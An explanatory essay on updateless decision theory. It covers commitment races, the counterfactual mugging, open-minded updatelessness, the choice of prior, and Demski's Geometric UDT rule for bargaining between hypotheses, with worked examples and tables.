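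Like paying Omega, this policy costs you money in the branch where you have to carry it out. Once the other player has demanded $6, accepting for certain would give Yudkowsky $4, but his policy gives him only $3.33 on average. The policy deters only players who take it into account, and one who would demand $6 regardless is the ultimatum game's version of the crazy predictor.

A harder question is who decides what is fair. Soto notes that the other player might have his own standard and punish anyone whose standard differs too much from his. Even without such punishment, if one player sincerely believes he deserves $6 and the other follows Yudkowsky's policy, they will fail to agree about one time in six, though neither is trying to take advantage of the other.

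Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to find a way of playing that gives nobody a reason to try to outwit the others. He says he was describing what a solution would have to achieve, and that he doesn't know how to derive one. Dai, who has thought about the problem since 2009, is not sure a good solution exists even in theory.

Greater intelligence may not be enough for agents to coordinate. Soto observes that a smarter player finds it easier to beat a given human at Go, but no easier to beat a copy of herself. As agents become more capable, they get better at finding ways both to cooperate and to get a larger share. Someone who expects them to coordinate has to assume the first ability grows faster.

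Game theorists have a related difficulty in determining which equilibrium players will reach. An equilibrium is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only her own. Ordinary Chicken has one equilibrium where the first driver dares and the second swerves, and another where they do the reverse. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls this problem unsolved and arguably unsolvable.

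Letting agents read each other's code helps in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can make cooperation stable even in a single round. But both players have to choose that program, so *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies players who may be wrong about which programs others will use and can fail to coordinate as a result.

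Other readers of Soto's essay thought an agent in a commitment race must be reasoning badly, because she treats accurate information about her opponent as a danger. But, as Soto told Yudkowsky, an updateless agent can learn something and still have decided in advance not to act on it. In a game of Chicken, two drivers crash if each has committed to driving straight whatever they learn about the other's move.

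*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), on artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents don't have to hurry to commit. An agent can think for as long as she likes, provided she commits before looking at the other agent's commitment. Each side can then choose a moderate demand and a rule that limits the damage if the two demands are slightly incompatible.

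In the post's example, two agents are dividing a pie and each demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with x percent, then

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x),

so x is 47. A small overlap has cost them 6% of the pie. The rule is much less forgiving when the demands are further apart. If each demands 60% and allows the other 40%, the same calculation leaves them with 20% each, and they have destroyed more than half of the pie. The proposal therefore works well only if both sides can guess roughly what the other will consider reasonable.

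The post's author later found what he called a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to her commitment and give way to any opponent who bound himself before he could have known about the exception. This saves her from fighting such opponents, and it can't encourage them, since they didn't know about it. But if many agents make this exception, someone who binds himself to a large demand without thinking about those agents will do well, and the race may start again.

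Another approach accepts that clashes may happen and tries to make them less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game will be played that leaves every player at least as well off, no matter how they would have played the original. In an example from *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, two countries can each claim a seaway through sea ice, and if both claim all of it, they invade each other. They can guarantee a better result by committing to settle the dispute through a less destructive substitute game.

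This works only if making a clash milder doesn't lead the players to take more risks. If Alice lost 3 in a crash instead of 10, always daring would be worth −3p, so she would dare whenever p was below 1/3 instead of 1/10. At p = 0.3, daring would lose her 0.9 on average, less than the 1 she loses by giving way, but she would crash into every crazy predictor she met.

### A possibility Alice has not considered

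An agent who commits early may have the wrong probabilities, and she may also have failed to think of some possibilities, such as an opponent who won't swerve. Macé and colleagues ask what an updateless agent should do when she later thinks of such a possibility. They call this awareness growth and compare it to discovering a rule halfway through a board game.

Alice can't handle this kind of discovery by conditioning, because she was certain that her predictor was normal. To account for crazy predictors, she has to choose a new prior over a larger set of possibilities.

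A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan. She is dynamically consistent, but her plan may leave out something important. It may even become impossible to follow, for instance if the rule she has just discovered forbids her next move.

An open-mindedly updateless agent replaces her prior with the one she now thinks she should have started with, if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now. She then follows the policy that is best by this new prior, among those consistent with her past actions.

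Suppose Alice starts out aware only of normal predictors. She plans always to dare and expects the predictor to swerve. It dares instead, which makes her think of the crazy type for the first time. She asks what probability p she should have given that type before the game. If she decides on 50%, always daring was worth −5 and giving way was worth −1, so she swerves. If she decides on 5%, always daring was worth −0.5, so she dares.

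The predictor's dare makes Alice consider that the predictor might be crazy, but she doesn't count the dare as evidence for this. She then judges her policies from her perspective before the game. An updateful agent would swerve even if she thought only 5% of predictors were crazy.

A normal predictor can take advantage of this. If it foresees that Alice would dare even after thinking of the crazy type, it swerves, and the thought never occurs to her. If it foresees that the thought would make her swerve, it dares in order to make her think of the crazy type. She then swerves and loses 1, though she would have lost nothing if she had kept to her original plan. The predictor has made her consider a real possibility that happens not to be true this time, whereas a fraud who poses as Omega tells her something false.

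Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth when two conditions hold. The adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the policy she then considers best does worse against that adversary than the one she considered best before. Alice meets both conditions when her revised p is above 1/10, because against a normal predictor she gets −1 by swerving and would have gotten 0 by daring.

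### Choosing between the best policy and an unexploitable one

Alice can be open-minded in two ways. Under ex ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (EA-OMU), she always switches to the policy that is best by her revised prior. Under unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU), she does the same unless switching would make her exploitable, in which case she keeps a policy she accepted before her awareness grew. Unlike a closed-minded agent, a UE-OMU agent who discovers a new rule while playing alone will change her plan, since no opponent can profit from the change.

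If Alice decides that p should have been 1/2, the versions compare as follows:

| Version | Alice's response to a dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average by the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA-OMU | Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| UE-OMU | Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Closed-minded | Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |

Swerving is best ex ante, but a normal predictor can exploit it. Daring prevents this but loses five times as much on average. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent can't always have a policy that is both optimal ex ante and unexploitable.

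The example allows Alice only to dare or to swerve. If she could answer a dare by randomizing, daring slightly more than 10% of the time, and the predictor couldn't foresee which she would do, a normal predictor would swerve and couldn't exploit her. This policy would also be better than always giving way as long as p was below about 53%. Randomizing can therefore make the conflict less common, but she still has to choose if crazy predictors are common enough.

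Macé and colleagues prefer EA-OMU and think UE-OMU gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation. They consider doing what is best ex ante a central reason for being updateless, and swerving is best by the prior Alice now endorses. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and given them the same probability, she would also have swerved, and would have lost 1 to every normal predictor. Being open-minded therefore leaves her no worse off than complete awareness would have.

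Kokotajlo objected that this doesn't end commitment races, because agents can compete to influence what others become aware of. If you behave in a way your opponents have never imagined, they may add agents like you to their priors and decide they should have given way. He asked why this was any better than ordinary exploitation. Someone who gives in to a threat could also say that she would have wanted to give in if she had always known the threat was coming.

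One co-author replied that the agent should be compared with someone who always knew such threats were possible, not with someone who knew she would receive a threat. Opponents therefore gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to consider anyway. This is a good answer if her revised prior is sound, but a person who has just seen something alarming may overestimate how common it is. If only 1 predictor in 100 is crazy and Alice puts the proportion at 1 in 2, she will give in when she should have refused, and every normal predictor will have a reason to alarm her.

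Soto thinks being open-minded doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and strategic strength, and only helps us look for partial commitments that seem safe. A reader replied that an open-minded agent can correct herself. If she learns of a specific reason why staying open-minded would harm her, such as opponents who punish it, she can stop. If she knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume there is one.

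Macé and colleagues suggest several reasons an open-minded agent might become closed-minded. She might find that reconsidering her policy takes too many resources, or fear that she will come to hold beliefs she doesn't now endorse. She might also expect others to treat her better if she were closed-minded, because a policy that never changes is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment. If her opponents see the same advantage, they too have a reason to stop reconsidering before she does.

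## Which prior to use, and whether it may be revised

Whether an updateless agent pays Omega depends on her prior, and updateless decision theory doesn't specify which prior she should have. In Nesov's case, people take the prior from the story, which gives heads and tails 0.5 each. Someone who wants to follow the theory in real life needs a prior that covers everything she might meet, and she could get one from at least five sources.

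### Five priors for one mugging

Suppose that ten years ago Omega picked up an old coin, tossed it without examining it and got tails. You read the result in a newspaper. A year later you resolved to be updateless. You have since heard that forgers used to make coins with tails on both sides, a possibility that had never occurred to you. Today Omega arrives, explains its usual terms for the first time and asks you for $100.

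With a reward of $10,000, paying is the better policy under any prior that gives heads more than 1 chance in 101.

| Prior | Chance of heads | Value of a policy of paying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your beliefs when you became updateless | 0 | −$100 | Refuse |
| Your reconstructed initial beliefs | 1/2 | $4,950 | Pay |
| A very broad prior | 1/2, but other worlds also depend on your answer | Depends on those worlds | Either |
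| Omega's beliefs before the toss | 1/2 | $4,950 | Pay |
| The prior you now think you should have had | 1/5 | $1,920 | Pay |

In the last row, you decide that you should have given two-tailed coins a 60% chance. Refusing would be the better policy only if that chance were above 98%. Omega offers so much that ordinary disagreements about the coin don't change which policy is better. If it offered only $150, paying would be better only if the chance of heads were above 40%, so you would refuse under the last prior but still pay under the second.

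**Your beliefs when you became updateless** are the easiest to find, because you only have to remember them. Using them also gives you the policy you would have bound yourself to that day. But the date is arbitrary. If you had made your resolution before you read the newspaper, you would pay Omega today, even though you would know exactly the same things as you do now.

Wyeth talked to many updateless decision theorists over a week and reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that they disagree about how far back an agent should go for its prior. One option is the prior it had when it came into existence, or soon after, when it knew the basic facts about the universe. Wyeth says the agent can't just make all its commitments then, because no agent can think through every possible commitment at birth, so it has to work out later what it would have committed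 to.

Cohesive decision theory uses **your reconstructed initial beliefs**, and Meacham considers several meanings of "initial". It could mean the first beliefs you ever had, but he finds it arbitrary to prefer those to, say, your last ones. He is more attracted to "ur-priors", the degrees of belief you ought to have if you had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think everyone has the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians think they can differ between people. A third possibility, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial beliefs of an ideal person in your situation.

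An ur-prior that treats the two sides of the coin alike tells you to pay, whatever you have read in the newspaper. The difficulty is finding out what your ur-prior is, since nobody remembers having no evidence. Meacham has a version of his theory for people who are unsure. It averages over the initial beliefs you might have had, weighted by how likely you now think each one is:

CoEU₂(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : S) × u(wⱼ)

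Here cr(icᵢ) is your current degree of belief that icᵢ was your initial probability function, and u is your current utility function. If you are 90% sure that you initially gave heads a probability of 1/2 and 10% sure that you gave it 0, the expected value of paying is 0.9 × $4,950 − 0.1 × $100 = $4,445. Because cr represents your current beliefs, new evidence about your initial beliefs can change what you should do, even though new evidence about the coin can't.

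**A very broad prior** doesn't require you to know anything about your past. The usual example is Solomonoff's prior, which favors worlds that a short computer program can describe. Its supporters call it objective and universal. *Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* notes the well-known problem that the prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect the programming language. A world with a short description in one language may need a long one in another.

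Pruss (2026) imagines a language in which only fairies have short descriptions, so that anyone who uses it starts out nearly certain of fairies. Choosing a language whose basic terms match the real divisions in nature might avoid this, but Pruss objects that we would then have to finish much of science before we could start it. He thinks in practice we pretty much have to begin with an ordinary human language.

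The choice of language matters more to an updateless agent than to an updateful one. The weights in two such languages differ by at most a fixed factor, which enough evidence will outweigh for an updateful agent, but an updateless agent keeps its original weights whatever the evidence. For example, the predictor Nomega gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If Nomega's description is two bits longer than Omega's, Nomega has a quarter of Omega's weight and an updateless agent should pay Omega. In a language where the two descriptions are equally long, the agent should refuse.

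Demski argued against using **Omega's beliefs before the toss**, a choice that may seem natural because Omega designed the bet. In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, he thought another participant was suggesting something like this, and objected that you would then accept every counterfactual mugging, including bad deals such as giving up $10 for $1 million in a world you had always considered wildly improbable. If you gave that world one chance in a billion, you would pay almost $10, on average, for an expected gain of a tenth of a cent.

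Demski also saw no standpoint from which this choice of prior made sense. He thinks the main purpose of UDT is to leave an agent no reason to change how she decides. She has no such reason if she follows the policy that is best by her own prior, but she may have one if she follows the policy that is best by Omega's.

Demski then had second thoughts, because Omega might make its prediction using a copy of you whose prior it has altered, so that the copy expects the world where you are asked for money to be unlikely. You would want this copy to pay, because its answer determines whether you get the million. The copy, going by its own prior, would want you to pay too. Demski first called this unfair, because nobody can be expected to do well if Omega may edit their mind. He then suggested that you and the copy might cooperate, like two players in a prisoner's dilemma. But he still thought you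 should refuse if your own prior made the request likely and the reward very unlikely.

An open-mindedly updateless agent uses **the prior it now thinks it should have had**. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the people who proposed the idea says they had two kinds of revision in mind. The agent might become aware of a new possibility, such as two-tailed coins, or it might change its mind about how to set priors, for example by deciding that simple hypotheses deserve more weight. The second kind would let the agent adopt an objective prior if it came to believe there was one.

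The main danger is that you will update without noticing. You are supposed to decide how common two-tailed coins seemed before the toss, but you already know that the coin landed tails, as a two-tailed coin always would. If you start with a 60% probability that the coin is two-tailed and count the result as evidence, you will arrive at 75%. You may then sincerely believe that your estimate should have been 75% before the toss.

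### Giving a machine the human prior

Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that you should keep learning which prior is correct, even if you are updateless about coins. He presents the argument as a conversation with an imaginary defender of UDT. Suppose we have discovered exactly what humans value and can build a machine that follows UDT with those values. We still have to choose its prior.

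The defender wants the machine to use exactly our own prior. A broader prior would make it sacrifice things we care about for the sake of worlds we don't believe in, and a better-informed one might make it refuse bargains we would gladly have made. Demski points out that nobody knows exactly what the human prior is, so the defender proposes that the machine estimate it by learning about humans.

The defender agrees that the machine should find out which prior is ours and then use only that one, rather than being updateless about this question too. Suppose we have narrowed the human prior down to P₁ and P₂, and the machine will be able to tell which one better represents our beliefs, though we can't. Suppose also that P₁ is correct, and that giving P₂ half the weight would lead to a catastrophe by P₁'s standards.

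Demski replies that the defender has just proposed the theory he was arguing against. Demski argues that we are in the same position as the machine because we are still working out which prior is correct, so we should update our prior as we learn more about this.

One commenter didn't see why the machine would have to update. He imagined two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation that reveals which is which. Suppose that, under a UDT machine's prior, the $100 is in whichever envelope the calculation picks out. The machine then never has to change its prior. If it has time, it will do the calculation and open the right envelope. If it doesn't, it will open neither, because opening one at random would lose an average of $4,950.

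Demski agreed that ordinary UDT handles many cases like this. It has trouble with "nosy neighbors", which are hypotheses that make claims about other worlds as well as their own. In the envelope example, one such hypothesis is that the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right one does. The machine could then have a reason to open the left envelope even after calculating that the money is in the right one.

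Another reader objected that it may not be safe to update even on which prior you endorse, because this is a fact about the world like any other, and other agents could punish you for responding to it. Demski was willing to assume that nobody does this, as long as the resulting theory also behaves fairly sensibly if somebody does. His thought experiment therefore gives a good reason to update on which prior you endorse when you are dealing with your own ignorance, but a weaker one when you are dealing with an opponent.

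### Whether you can distrust your own prior

The imaginary defender replies, as a subjectivist, that a prior is just an agent's own view of the world, and that the agent has to trust it because it is the most accurate description she can give.

He supports this with a result by the philosopher Ben Levinstein. If you rate sets of beliefs by how useful you expect them to be in later decisions, you will tend to rate your own highest. Under the scoring rule in Alice and Bob's card game, Bob always expects to score best by stating the probability he actually assigns to the card being High. If he thinks it is 0.7, he expects to lose 0.21 by stating 0.7, and 0.25 by stating 0.5 or 0.9.

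Demski answers that this applies only to beliefs you can write down in full. Bob can't consistently think that 0.5 is a better opinion than his own 0.7, but he can think that Alice's opinion is better, whatever it is, because she has seen the card. In the same way, you can expect your future beliefs to be more accurate than your present ones, because you don't yet know what they will be.

The defender replies that Bob will adopt Alice's opinion by ordinary conditioning once he learns it, so he never needs to replace his prior. Demski objects that Bob's prior would have to cover every set of beliefs Alice might have, and it may be too small for that if her beliefs are as complex as his. An agent with limited computing power may need less computation to switch to better beliefs than to plan in advance for all the beliefs it might come to trust. But Demski worries that this answer still treats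 UDT as the ideal and revision as a way to approximate it.

Subjectivists face the further problem that people can be uncertain which prior best represents their beliefs. Lopez-Wild (2026) argues in *Testing for Priors* that this happens in common statistical problems, even if beliefs need only be coherent, as subjective Bayesians hold. His method for finding suitable priors can yield several with a claim to represent the same person. He also proves that these priors have good merging properties, which concern how far people's opinions come together as they see more evidence. This result helps an updateless agent less than it helps people who update, because the updateless agent keeps judging policies by whichever prior she chose.

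Doubting your own prior is also hard to fit into some theories of rational belief. In *A modesty proposal*, Carr (2019) argues that theories that derive the rules of rational belief from the pursuit of accuracy face serious challenges in allowing people to be uncertain about which priors are rational. Demski's position therefore needs some standard for priors besides how accurate they look to the agent who has them.

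Demski calls his standard "subjectively objective". When we ask which prior to use against Omega, we assume that 0.5 is in some sense the right weight for heads, even though we know that the coin landed tails. A strict subjectivist would say that no coin is really fair, because it lands one way or the other and the 50% only describes our ignorance. Demski regards a toss as fair if he can naturally see it as part of a series in which about half the tosses land heads, with no other pattern that a limited mind could exploit. This works well for coins, but it is less clear how to apply it to Lizard World, since we have no series of worlds in which to count the ones that lizards run.

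The weights in a prior could also express how much you care about each branch. In the comments on a later post, Demski says that probabilities feel more like degrees of caring in UDT than in other theories. If that is all they are, a prior can't be mistaken. Someone who refuses to pay Omega may not care about the reward branch, in which case the argument for paying would give her no reason to pay.

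One might defend a broad prior by saying that all the worlds it covers exist. Demski suspects that subjectivists sometimes slip into this view when they treat Solomonoff's prior as a description of a multiverse of all computations. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in such a multiverse. Even if it exists, he expects that in our universe, agents who care only about this universe will outcompete those who care about the others.

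The defender also argues that an agent who revises her beliefs is unstable, because she has a reason to make herself updateless. Demski replies that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged either. One reader doubts that it would, and compares a person deciding how to program a machine with the machine making the same decision for itself a thousand years later. The person's decision is probably correlated with those of other people, and the machine's with those of other machines, so the person may not want the machine to choose by its own version of UDT. Demski thinks an extra assumption could rule this out, but agrees that it is a big one.

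### Bargaining between hypotheses

If an agent may depart from her original prior, she needs a rule for how far to go. Demski proposed one in November 2025 in *Geometric UDT*. He treats the agent's hypotheses as parties to a negotiation and guarantees each of them at least what it would get from an agent who simply updated. The rule has four steps:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on.
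2. Find the policy F that an updateful agent would follow. This is the fallback, which applies if the hypotheses can't agree on anything better.
3. For each possible policy π, calculate how much better it does than F if a given hypothesis is true. This is the hypothesis's gain.
4. Among the policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than F, choose the one with the largest product of gains.

In symbols, the agent maximizes

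Πᵢ [EU(π | Hᵢ) − EU(F | Hᵢ)],

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. This is the Nash bargaining solution, with hypotheses in place of people. A product favors even divisions: gains of 5 and 5 give 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give only 9. Demski says he chose Nash's solution mostly out of habit and that others might work.

His main example is the AI that gives even odds to puppies or rainbows being what matters, in the version where both hypotheses are nosy neighbors. If puppies are what matters, they are worth 90 in each of the two possible worlds. If rainbows are what matters, they are worth 100 in each.

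| Policy | Value if puppies matter | Value if rainbows matter | Average | Gains over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 | +90 and −100 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 | −90 and +100 |
| Make what the evidence favors | 90 | 100 | 95 | 0 and 0 |
| Make the opposite | 90 | 100 | 95 | 0 and 0 |

Ordinary UDT chooses the policy with the highest average utility, which is to always make rainbows. Geometric UDT rules this policy out because it would reduce utility under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0. The 90 comes from the fallback, which is what an updateful AI would do: make whichever the evidence favors. With these numbers, no mixture of puppies and rainbows helps one hypothesis without hurting the other, so the AI can do no better than the fallback.

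A small change to the example makes a bargain possible. Suppose that rainbows are worth 150 in the world where the evidence favors puppies, because they are easier to make there, and that puppies are worth 120 in the world where the evidence favors rainbows. An AI that makes the opposite of what the evidence favors now gets 120 if puppies matter and 150 if rainbows matter. The gains are 30 and 50, and their product of 1,500 is the highest possible, so Geometric UDT chooses this policy. Ordinary UDT chooses it too, because its average of 135 is also the highest. The two theories can therefore agree when every hypothesis gains, but Geometric UDT rejects a policy that would make one of them lose.

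Demski describes the result as replacing the agent's honest prior with a fair one. A policy that can't be improved for one hypothesis without hurting another is also best, or tied for best, under some set of weights. In the original example, the fair weights are 10/19 for puppies and 9/19 for rainbows, which give all four policies the same average of about 94.7. Raising the weight of puppies from 50% to about 53% is therefore enough to stop the AI from preferring rainbows everywhere. The agent can still act like a UDT agent with a fixed prior, but the bargaining determines that prior.

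### The rule applied to Omega

*Geometric UDT* doesn't apply the rule to Nesov's case, but the calculation is short. An updateful agent refuses to pay, so the fallback is worth $0 whichever way the coin lands. The result then depends on how the agent divides her prior.

Suppose she treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses. Paying gains $10,000 for the heads hypothesis and loses $100 for the tails hypothesis. Tails would be worse off than under the fallback, so there is no bargain and she refuses. Demski had observed in his earlier essay that the branch that benefits has nothing to offer the one that pays.

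Now suppose she has a single hypothesis, that an honest Omega is tossing a fair coin, and it covers both results of the toss. She pays, because paying has the usual expected gain of $4,950 and she has no other hypothesis under which it would lose money.

She can also pay when she treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses, if paying under each one brings her a gain under the other. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* builds on, a single toss settles two muggings, one that asks her to pay on heads and one that asks her to pay on tails. If she agrees to both, she gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so she accepts.

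| Game | How she divides her prior | Gain from paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mugging | Heads and tails are separate | +$10,000 for heads, −$100 for tails | Refuse |
| One mugging | The coin falls within one hypothesis | +$4,950 | Pay |
| Two opposite muggings | Heads and tails are separate | +$9,900 for each | Pay in both |

The last row assumes that the updateful agent would refuse to pay after either result, as a CDT agent would. A commenter on *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* pointed out that an EDT agent may get the $9,900 without being updateless, if she sees her choice after one result as strong enough evidence of what she would do after the other. The fallback then already yields $9,900 under each hypothesis, so bargaining cannot improve on it.

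The choice of fallback can matter as much as the division of the prior. In a footnote to the earlier essay, Demski imagines that you have $500 and that Omega will ask for $100 on five occasions, all based on one toss. He sets the fallback at having no money at all and multiplies the amounts you would end up with in the two branches:

| Times you pay | Money after heads | Money after tails | Product |
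|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

You should pay twice and then stop. An ordinary UDT agent who values every dollar equally would pay all five times. If the fallback were instead the original $500, which an updateful agent would still have, every payment would leave the tails hypothesis worse off, and you would never pay.

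If you accept Demski's argument about the human prior, a natural way to divide the prior is to make each candidate for the correct prior a separate hypothesis and leave coin tosses inside them. The agent would then pay Omega but still learn which prior was right. However, some uncertainties don't clearly belong on either side. For example, you could include the possibility that the person asking for $100 is a fraud within a hypothesis, or make it a hypothesis of its own. If you include it, paying can still be a good bet even with 49 frauds for every honest Omega. If you make it separate, paying loses $100 under that hypothesis, so you refuse however unlikely you think fraud is.

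In effect, the agent can't make a change that would leave her worse off than the fallback under even one hypothesis. This protects her from lizards who want her to walk backward on Earth, because doing so would make her life there worse. But it gives more influence to lizards who reward updateful behavior. The fallback already earns their reward, and paying Omega would lose it, so she can't pay even if these lizards have a prior weight of one in a billion and offer a single dollar.

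### Objections to the bargaining rule

One commenter pointed out that if two hypotheses both lose, the product of their losses is positive, so an agent who looked only at the product might choose a policy worse than the fallback. The fourth step prevents this by requiring that no hypothesis end up worse off.

Demski suggested giving more probable hypotheses more influence, which is usually done by raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability. The same commenter worried that this would give unlikely hypotheses more weight whenever gains were smaller than 1. This isn't a serious problem, because changing the units of gain multiplies every policy's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. But weighting by probability doesn't remove the veto either, so how the prior is divided still matters.

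A commenter raised a more basic objection, that the AI in Demski's example should always make rainbows. If every world matters equally under both hypotheses, there is no point in finding out which world you are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. He suspected that this conclusion looks wrong to us because people aren't really uncertain between two fixed sets of values. They want the AI to follow a good process for working out what matters, and an AI built to do that wouldn't reason this way.

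Demski replied that the answer depends on what the 50% means. If you care about puppies and rainbows equally, the AI should make rainbows. If you have true values but don't know what they are, he wants a guarantee that the AI will serve them, and always making rainbows would be a catastrophe if you turned out to love puppies. He said you can know that Geometric UDT is better by your true values, whatever they are.

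That is true compared with updating, in the sense that you can't do worse, but not compared with always making rainbows. If rainbows are what matters, always making them is worth 200, and Geometric UDT gets only 100. So the rule protects you from the worst result but gives up some of the possible gain, and someone willing to gamble on her values can reasonably reject it. Demski seemed to see the commenter's point in an earlier draft that he included with his reply.

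Another commenter suggested the simpler solution of building the AI to care only about matching its actions to the evidence in its own world. There would then be no nosy neighbors, and ordinary UDT would follow the evidence. This solves the example, but Demski had already said in the post that he didn't want to exclude nosy hypotheses, because human values may be nosy.

Demski acknowledges that his rule does poorly when some hypotheses have opposed values. If one hypothesis values exactly what another wants to avoid, any policy that helps one hurts the other, so neither can gain from a bargain. Since the rule multiplies the gains, the product is zero even if every other hypothesis would benefit. Adding such a pair to the puppy and rainbow bargain above lowers its score from 30 × 50 = 1,500 to 30 × 50 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as the fallback's, so the agent is indifferent between the bargain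 and the fallback. Demski confirmed to a commenter that a single conflicting pair is enough to cause this.

A hypothesis under which nobody asks you for money has the same effect on Nesov's case, because your answer to Omega doesn't make you better off under that hypothesis. You could fix this by leaving out of the product any hypothesis under which you can't do better without doing worse under another. Demski expects some improvement of this kind to be possible.

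The repair doesn't help if the set of hypotheses is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite. No change of policy can then do better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another, so there are no bargains to find. Demski says this will commonly happen with machine learning techniques. He suggests that the agent might look for a policy that is best for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, with the coalition designed so that it very probably includes human values. Someone would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out before knowing which is correct.
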